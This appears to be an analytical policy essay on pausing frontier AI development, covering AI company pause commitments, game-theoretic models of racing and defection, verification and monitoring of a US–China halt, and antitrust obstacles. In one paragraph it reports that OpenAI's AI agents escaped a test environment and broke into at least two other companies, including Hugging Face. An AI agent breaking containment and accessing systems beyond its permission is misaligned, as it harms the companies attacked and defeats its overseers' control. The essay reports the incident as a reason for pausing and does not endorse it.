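The biologists who signed the Berg letter stopped first and then asked others to join them. The heads of the leading AI companies have mostly been more cautious, offering to stop if their rivals do. Demis Hassabis made such an offer at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Dario Amodei agreed there that a joint pause would be "better for the world" but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

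### Promises and pauses in 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This commitment applied whatever its rivals did, but Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry and will not commit to alone.

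Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced this situation. It gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally because it expected others to continue, as critics of a halt predict careful developers will.

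Besides citing its rivals, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It kept some commitments that apply when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are also following the stricter recommendations.

In June, Anthropic made a broader conditional offer in *When AI builds itself*, saying it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop on the same terms and to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic also concluded that it could stop alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front.

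OpenAI was the next company to stop, and it did so alone. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week later, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz quotes a count that about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz considered xAI the only conspicuous absence.

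In September Amodei set out a three-step plan. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also paused model launches and would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. Anthropic did not first ask its rivals to take the same steps.

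Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. Lifland's median estimate is that it will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He estimates that the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Both men could be right about the six weeks, since a delay can take away much of a company's lead over its rivals and still hardly slow AI progress.

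Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about a full stop. Amodei still considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because he sees great benefits in AI and believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That is still a promise to stop alone, but it includes no test for when to stop, and Anthropic would be the judge. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China allows, so his plan calls for an early pause and an international deal.

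Companies have been willing to stop alone for short periods, when they had security problems to fix. They offer to stop for longer only if their rivals stop first. If each company waits for the others, none of them stops, even if every offer is sincere.

### How far two firms go when they can see each other

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms in this position. The firms start with equally advanced technology and improve it at the same speed until they stop. A firm that has stopped cannot restart. It keeps earning from what it has already built, but earns less if its rival continues. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The rate of disaster, λ, depends only on how advanced the leading firm is, which makes the model a strict weakest-link case.

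Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Developing for a little longer raises a firm's future profits by some percentage, but risks losing all of them in a disaster. The firm is better off continuing as long as the gain is larger than the risk. Continuing looks most attractive to a firm that expects its rival to develop no further, but even that firm would stop at some point. Fudenberg and Koh show that neither firm goes past that point.

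If one firm stops at the ceiling, the other sees that it really has stopped, and stops as well. Each can foresee this, so neither has to fear stopping first. Competition gives each firm at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would have, so development does not end before the point a monopolist would have chosen.

One of the paper's examples shows how much competition matters. If the unit of time is a year, each firm's market grows at a rate of 0.3 a year as its technology improves, while the rate of disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. If the firms always split the customers evenly, they stop after one year, when the rate of disaster reaches 0.3 and they have run a 22% risk of disaster. If customers move towards whichever firm is ahead, and this effect is moderate, the firms may continue for three and a half years, until the rate of disaster is 0.8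 and they have run a total risk of 78%.

With perfect information, the firms therefore stop racing, but not necessarily at a safe point. They weigh only their own profits, so they stop later than everyone else would have wanted.

### When a stop goes unnoticed

A company may not know for some time that its rival has stopped. In the model, news of a stop arrives after a random delay averaging 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. During this delay, the company that stopped falls behind its rival and remains exposed to the danger. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race forever, although each would prefer that both stopped.

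Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a case in which the danger is already so high that both firms want a joint stop at once. Stopping first then beats racing forever if the detection rate is above

ω̄ = rα / (λ − α + β).

Here r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The rate of disaster, λ, is now constant.

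Their example sets r at 0.1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and λ at 1. Measured in years of current profit, a firm's future is worth 10 if both firms stop now, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does. A firm that stops first therefore risks losing 0.44 for a chance to gain nearly 9. The threshold is 0.1 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 + 0.25), or 1/15, so stopping first is worthwhile if the average detection lag is shorter than 15 years.

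This threshold is surprisingly lenient, given that disaster strikes after one year on average. With a 15-year lag, the rival has only a one in sixteen chance of noticing before the disaster, but that is enough to justify the gamble because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. The threshold would be stricter if the technology were less dangerous or more profitable. Lowering λ to 0.6, for example, cuts the longest tolerable lag to seven years.

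Below the threshold, the firms might race to disaster or stop together. Above it, at least one firm will eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, because the firm that stops second earns a little more in the meantime. Economists call this a war of attrition.

Faster detection shortens the contest. With the same numbers and an average detection lag of one month, stopping second is worth about 9.6 years of profit and stopping first about 9.1. Each firm loses about 0.6 years of profit for every month that both hold out. Neither can gain much by waiting, and on average the firms overshoot the ceiling by a period comparable to the lag.

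### A rival that may never stop

The result changes when each firm suspects that the other will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a "crazy type", but a firm that sincerely doubted the danger would behave the same way. Its rival cannot tell which type it faces.

Two rational firms can still stop, either together on an agreed date or with one stopping first and hoping the other follows when it finds out. An agreed date requires less trust, but each firm is tempted to let the date pass and keep developing until it has proof that its rival stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones, depending on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. With the numbers above and an average lag of two years, the boundaries between the zones are at about 9% and 17%.

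When trust is below 9%, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may both stop on an agreed date, but they may also race forever, because neither is willing to go first. Above 17%, a firm that expects its rival to hold out for long does better by stopping first, so two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. If each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being rational, the probability that two rational firms never stop is at most about 4%.

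These boundaries are low because the example assumes extreme danger and a large benefit from a joint stop. If λ were 0.6 instead of 1, the middle zone would disappear, and each firm would stop only if it thought the other was at least 38% likely to be rational. The percentages are illustrations, not estimates of how much AI companies need to trust one another.

Faster detection can make a halt harder to reach before it makes it easier. Suppose λ is 1 again and each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. If a stop takes more than about two years and four months to detect, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would mean running the risk for too long. If detection is faster than that, waiting adds less risk, so each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped, and neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the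 average lag falls below about seven months, because a rational rival will then follow soon enough.

Anthropic's offer to stop if others verifiably do is close to this strategy of waiting for proof. Better verification would make such offers easier to act on, but if every company made the same offer, one would still have to stop first or all would have to agree on a date. With these numbers, the perverse effect occurs only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. At higher levels of trust, faster detection never makes disaster certain.

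### Suspecting a defector and having one

All of these favourable results, in which cooperation can survive a great deal of suspicion, concern two firms that are both in fact rational. In the model, if one of them is the type that never stops, disaster comes sooner or later whatever the other does. When each firm has a 90% chance of being rational, there is still a 19% chance that at least one is not. When each has a 50% chance, that figure rises to 75%, even though this level of trust is well inside the highest zone.

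The other firm would also lose its reason to comply. Once it knew its rival would never stop, it could expect 1.18 years of profit from racing and only 0.74 from stopping. In the model by Roussel and his co-authors, a leader sometimes did better to stay paused while its rival raced, because joining the race would have made a catastrophe more likely. In the present model, a second firm joining the race adds nothing to the danger, so it doesn't have that reason to stop.

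This outcome follows mostly from Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions. In their model, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, and the other firms have no way to restrain one that continues. Governments could cut off a defector's chips or electricity, which no firm in the model can do.

The model also has only two firms. The argument for a ceiling extends to more firms when they can all see each other, but Fudenberg and Koh work out the effects of delay and distrust only for two. A dozen developers would include more potential defectors and more companies hoping that somebody else would stop first.

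Their assumption that a firm can never restart fits a halt less well, since a halt is by definition temporary. A company that could restart would risk less by stopping first, because it could rejoin the race if nobody followed. But its rivals would have less reason to trust that it had stopped for good. Fudenberg and Koh leave that problem to later work. They also assume that news of a stop is always true, which rules out a violator that only pretends to have stopped.

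### Agreements between companies and the law

A government could address this problem by passing a law that makes every company in the country stop on the same day. No company would then have to go first or rely on its competitors' good faith, and any that disobeyed would face the country's courts and police.

The US government has already held back individual models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, Fortune reported. The administration acted with few rules and little transparency, and it restricted access to finished models, not the training of new ones.

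Amodei wants a firmer legal basis. In June he called for mandatory testing for several risks, including loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he went further and proposed that the government be able to block a model's release and its training or use inside the company. He also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve its successors. Lifland supports the power to block models, though he expects disputes over how to use it. He estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and would like a longer one.

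Without a law providing for a halt, American companies that agreed to stop together might be violating antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause could fall into this category because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

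A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

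The terms that would make a pause work also make it legally riskier. A firm commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties are all evidence of an agreement between competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle zone, rational firms can stop only by agreeing on a date, and an agreed date is the sort of evidence a prosecutor would look for.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed scheme for a pause among companies. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and pause work on similar models. The other developers would be told of the result and pause their own similar work. The first developer would then investigate the problem and add safeguards. Work would resume only when the models met a safety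 threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and withhold related research. They cannot restrict access to a model whose weights anyone can download, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to make the weights of frontier models public.

They describe four versions of the scheme. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

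| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Low |
| Agreement among developers | The developers | The developers together | High |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Lower than for a direct agreement |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Largely removed |

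Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising because it seems both useful and achievable, but they think the law should eventually require pauses. Pausing voluntarily, without an agreement, carries little legal risk but gives companies little assurance that their rivals will pause too. A contract gives more assurance, but a developer could break it and pay the damages if it thought its new model was worth more. A shared auditor would apply the same tests to every company. However, Felstead warns that one company's failed test would limit another's output, so a court might treat the companies' separate contracts with the auditor as a single restraint of trade.

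A company could also abuse the scheme. A leader might trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a company that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest open testing procedures and protection for whistleblowers, which would make manipulation riskier.

Anthropic's experience since 2023 suggests a more basic difficulty in knowing when a model has failed. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But these tests don't show that the risk is high, either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a company can't determine how risky its own models are, its competitors will be reluctant to stop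 work because of its findings.

A halt with a fixed starting date, or a limit on compute, would not depend on such tests, but it would still need protection from antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead would like any new guidelines to cover safety agreements. He considers legislation a cleaner solution, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, but he also thinks it is the least likely to come soon.

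An American law would leave foreign developers free to continue. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought the fear of China catching up was overblown. They expected pauses to be short and American export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China. They also thought Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models, but that is hard to defend now that several of them compete close behind the Americans. The argument about short pauses is still persuasive. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, as Amodei says, a six-week national pause would use up only part of it. But the years of slower progress that Lifland considers necessary would need China's cooperation.

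## Catching up with a halted leader and the time left to respond

If a country with a six-month lead halts, its rival may need more than six months to catch up, because the rival has been learning from the leader and has less and less left to learn once the leader stops. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long catching up takes and what that implies for an agreement in which both countries stop but either might cheat. His test case is Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project.

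### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A in the form of a scenario. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and let AI improve slowly. In 2035, when models match the best human experts, the two countries halt frontier development until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

The two countries do not trust each other, so the plan relies on verification. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

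Companies would also have to publish nearly all their research, but not their model weights. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, gives a very rough guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak as a result. The planners accept this because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and they think outside experts would catch mistakes that officials and companies miss.

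Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the planners put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the planners, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In Gan's model, a follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward by an amount a each month. Diffusion, meaning what it gets from the leader's ideas, publications, models and leaks, closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts with a gap of G₀, the gap G shrinks at the rate a + δG, so that after t months

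G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The quantity u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace with the leader, the leader's raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀) months, the time the follower would need to close the gap at its original speed. Catching up takes longer than the raw lead by a factor of (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, because diffusion fades as the gap closes.

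Gan takes his figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes much of China's progress to American algorithms and to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

With a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months, the factor is 2 and u is about 3.9. Diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's initial progress and closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. The follower covers 69% of the distance in the first six months and the other 31% in the next six. By the end, it moves at a fifth of its original speed because its own research is the only remaining source of progress.

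The 80% is calculated from the two estimates, not measured, and it is sensitive to them. A raw lead of four months would make it 94%, and a lead of eight months would make it 58%. If catching up took only six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, and the raw lead were also six months, diffusion would contribute nothing and the leader would have no extra time.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's full calibration, in which better models also speed up research, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full-speed pace. A leader that goes at least that fast never loses its lead. Because research has diminishing returns to compute, keeping that minimum pace takes only 0.86% of the leader's compute. But at that pace the lead shrinks almost to nothing, so the leader would have hardly any time to react if something went wrong.

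### Why the response window shrinks

The full model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Installed compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples each year. Quadrupling the compute spent on research only doubles its pace, so research capacity doubles once a year.

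If both countries halt at the start of this period, the gap between them stays the same, but data centres keep growing because companies still serve customers and do safety research. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more compute. It would catch up in 12 months if it cheated from the start of the halt, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two.

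The response window is the time the leader has to notice a secret advance and act before it becomes decisive. Gan equates it with the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation are fast enough when the halt begins, but a year into the halt, the follower would pass the leader before they discovered the violation.

### What it costs to deter a breakout

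The two countries periodically review the agreement, and at each review both choose whether to keep to the halt or secretly advance. Gan gives each of them these payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both halt | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

He calculates the payoffs by assuming that survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, with control shared equally unless one country breaks out. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries halt, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and halting subtracts 0.2. If both halt, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

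Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring turns up evidence of a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance that it finds nothing during a response window of w months is e^(−mw). If it does find something, the other country restarts and both end up racing. A country does better to comply if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)).

This holds when mw is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a window w of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032 per month, so inspectors can take up to 31 months on average to find a violation. Detection can be surprisingly slow because a cheat who is caught loses much more than one who succeeds gains.

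Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m. Before monitoring costs, a halt is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, monitoring deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the halt, and after that the countries will not accept enough monitoring to deter a breakout. At month 18, a halt is still worth 1.04 to each after monitoring costs, slightly more than a race. At month 24, it would be worth 0.70, less than a race.

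Even while the agreement holds, monitoring makes a breakout unattractive without making it unlikely to succeed. At the deterrence threshold, a breakout succeeds 68% of the time. If the two countries spent all they gain from the halt on monitoring, a breakout at the start would still succeed 51% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would cost each of them 5.2, more than three times what the halt is worth to them.

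The agreement depends heavily on both governments seeing the stakes as Gan describes them. If one government believes there is no risk of catastrophe, its gain from the halt falls from 1.5 to 0.6, it is more tempted to break out, and the critical window rises to about 54 months. In the model, no agreement with that government could start.

### What moves the date

Gan changes one input at a time to see how long cooperation would last. His proposed halt is 36 months long.

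| Change | Last month when cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
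| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |
| Both do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement holds through month 31.8, the end of the period the game covers. A party that started cheating after that could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

The results for similar rivals are discouraging. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because it can rely on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But if monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and an agreement could at least begin. If two countries are level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so the outcome depends on how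 big a lead it needs.

Shared safety research makes the halt more valuable, so the follower has less reason to try to catch up, even though it could do so just as fast. In Gan's simulation, a follower that matched the leader's safety work would cut the risk during and after a 36-month halt by about a third. When Gan applies the same reduction to the 10% risk in the game, the value of a halt rises from 2.5 to 2.6 and the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

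### What a halt achieves if someone continues

Gan separately simulates the chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The results depend on when the danger ends. Under his main rule, it ends for everyone once the first country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because that country stops the other's programme. Under the alternative rule, the other country continues and goes through the same dangerous period itself.

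| | First arrival ends the danger | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader halts, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both halt, for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Under the first rule, a defector adds little risk to a 12-month halt. If both countries halted for 12 months, the risk would be 27%, only two points lower than if the leader halted alone. The leader spends the year on safety research, restarts when the follower is about to catch up, and still finishes first. But the defector rules out a longer halt, because a leader halting alone has to restart after 12 months. A mutual halt of 36 months would lower the risk to 2.3%.

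The safety research matters more than the delay. If the leader stopped for a year but used all its compute to serve customers, the risk would be 71%, not much lower than if it had kept racing.

Under the second rule, a one-sided halt is nearly useless, because the follower eventually builds the same dangerous systems and Gan assumes that it learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the leader shared what it learned about safety and the follower adopted half of that progress, the risk after a one-sided halt would fall from 94% to 47%.

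The single-defector objection therefore depends on whether the leader, having finished first, could and would stop everyone else. Gan explicitly assumes this and does not derive it. Stopping everyone else would also require the leader to use a decisive advantage over another great power, which is one of the outcomes a halt might be meant to prevent.

### When a partial halt is worse than none

Opponents of a partial halt often say that it favours whoever is least careful. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause alone. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes a related test of good policy, which is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.

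Some of Gan's simulations support the argument. Gan tests several domestic limits on the leader while the follower races. One caps monthly risk, which slows development whenever the danger gets too high. Another makes researchers use models that are some months old. On the leader's side alone, the cap reduces the risk from 75% to 65%, and the older models reduce it to 68%. But with a racing follower, the cap raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the older models raise it to 87%.

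They do this by slowing the leader in the second half of the capability range, which holds three quarters of the danger and which a leader at full speed crosses in about three months. A leader that lingers there gives the follower time to catch up, and then there are two sets of very dangerous systems. Under the risk ceiling, the follower accounts for 47 percentage points of the risk, compared with 13 in an open race.

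Limits that spread the delay more evenly work better. If the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41%. If it cuts capability research further, to 0.85%, the risk rises to 67%, nearly all of it from the follower. So a leader facing a defector can restrain itself too much, even with a sensible kind of limit.

This finding is narrower than the slogan about favouring the least careful. In the same model, a complete halt at the start of the takeoff period, combined with safety research, cuts the risk by more than half. The two bad limits do harm only if the danger ends once the first country finishes. If both countries finish, the risk is 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the older models, which is no worse than in a race.

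The result is awkward for the AI Futures Project, whose numbers Gan uses, because in August the project called a well-run risk ceiling the ideal form of regulation. It reasoned that a ceiling would slow development late, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety, and estimated that such a regime could cut the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Unlike Gan's ceiling, which takes no account of the follower, the project's would be loosened if China sped up. By December, Lifland was arguing for caps on research compute and against ceilings of this kind for the time being.

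The AI Futures Project also thinks that restraint in the United States would slow China, which would have weaker American models to distill and steal. Gan's model includes this effect but leaves out another possibility the AI Futures Project raises, that American companies might use the time to improve their security and end up further ahead. The omission could matter a good deal. In a separate simulation, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to about 15 months and, if the leader uses all of the extra time, lowers the risk after a one-sided halt from 29% to 18%.

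### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes his figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which offered the first two only as examples. Some of these figures matter little to the agreement. Doubling the takeoff period moves the last supportable month only from 18.9 to 19.1, although it raises the risk after a 36-month mutual halt from 2.3% to 10.3%.

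The national payoffs matter more, and Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. He also chose the monitoring cost, which he sets at 27, and cooperation never starts if it is above 47. The real cost might be low compared with what is at stake. Plan A estimates that verification hardware would cost billions of dollars initially and then add 0.1 to 1% to the price of a new data centre. But inspections also reveal secrets to a rival, and Gan does not account for that.

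Gan's treatment of what counts as a decisive advance is harder to accept. In the game, the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes its frozen level. Yet in his own simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower passes that level but then loses its lead, because it has nobody left to learn from and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule with far more compute than it had before and reaches the end of the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. If finishing first is what matters, the halt survives this defector even though nobody responds to it. The defection would defeat the halt only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, as it might be if the follower could use it for a crippling cyberattack.

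The game and the simulation also differ in the risk they use. In the game, the agreement lasts until month 18.9 if a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, but the simulation puts that chance at 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting, as the leader sometimes did in the model by Roussel and his co-authors. Restarting would win back half of the strategic control, and that half is worth 2. With only a 20% chance of survival, the expected gain is 0.4, while the extra development alone reduces the leader's payoff by 0.6. The follower can work this out too, so the threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower from cheating.

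Safety research during the halt gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then last until month 10.4. If the risk in a race is much lower, at 28%, the threat works from the start, but a halt is worth so little more than racing that the agreement lasts only a few days. The 18.9 months in Gan's abstract is for a risk between these two, high enough to justify a halt but low enough that a restart is still worth the danger.

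Even where the model allows cooperation, countries might not cooperate. Racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so cooperation still requires each country to expect the other to comply.

### Plan A against the clock

Plan A's halt would last 60 months, about three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The plan would also narrow the gap between rivals, because publishing research lets other companies and countries catch up. Kokotajlo counts this as a benefit because it prevents a monopoly, but in Gan's model a narrower gap shortens the time to respond.

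However, the response window shrinks mainly because a secret programme's stock of compute can grow, and the plan would prevent that growth. If inspectors really controlled all new chips, the programme would have only those it had hidden at the beginning. Suppose these amount to 1.5% of the compute that a leader uses for research. By Gan's equations, the programme would need almost 12 years to make the progress that an open one makes in its first 12 months at full speed, which is close to the planners' own figure of more than a decade. If the hidden stock instead doubled every six months, it would need just over three years.

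Both calculations assume a halt at the start of the takeoff period, but Plan A would halt at the end, when the AI helping a secret programme would be far better. *Additional research for Plan A* also acknowledges that members of the planning team had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

A country that left the deal openly would be harder to handle than one that violated it in secret, because it could use all of its data centres at once. Kokotajlo warns in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed, the countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they had when they signed it. He says they should destroy the data centres built since then, which would restore roughly the original time to respond.

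*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments would probably not accept this. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but there is no equally clear sign that a rival has started a dangerous AI project, and experts would probably disagree about the evidence. Each government would have to worry that the other might destroy the data centres by mistake, or because it expected to suffer less from losing them.

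## What one actor needs to continue alone

Gan's follower starts only months behind the leader, with data centres, researchers and a model nearly as good. Very few actors are in that position. To reach a dangerous level while everyone else has stopped, a defector needs chips, the electricity to run them, people who know how to train a frontier model, and either good algorithms or someone else's model weights. Some of these are much harder to get than others.

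### Chips, power, people and models

The hardest requirement to meet alone is probably the ability to make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. TSMC's most advanced work depends on machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds them. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that the chip doesn't sit idle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his co-authors work, describes this supply chain in an essay on countries that stay outside a halt. MIRI adds that China is trying to reproduce every step but is making slow progress.

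Power and buildings are a serious obstacle only for a defector that wants to match the biggest developers. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. They usually take around two years to build, though Finke cites a plan to finish one in 12 months. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents running as efficiently as Colossus 2 would need less than 7 megawatts.

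Skilled researchers are scarce too. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so a handful who moved abroad could greatly help a lagging programme. Researchers' ideas are also valuable. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

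Model weights are the easiest input to get. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models of 2026 had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. An actor with no laboratory of its own could download an open-weight model and start from there.

Outside the United States, only China has all of these inputs in quantity. Since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. But Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the two countries' best models differ in performance by only 2.7%, although the United States produced 50 notable models and China 30. Both measures could be right, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. The lag in months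 is more useful for planning a halt, though a follower slows down as it runs out of things to learn from the leader, as in Gan's model.

### Three possible defectors

China is the clearest case of a major power that could continue alone. Huawei designs AI chips there and SMIC makes them without ASML's best machines. These chips are worse than Nvidia's and there are fewer of them, but China could keep making them even if every other country stopped selling to it. DeepSeek-R1, which is almost two years old, took about four times as much compute as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow. The United States could continue alone even more easily.

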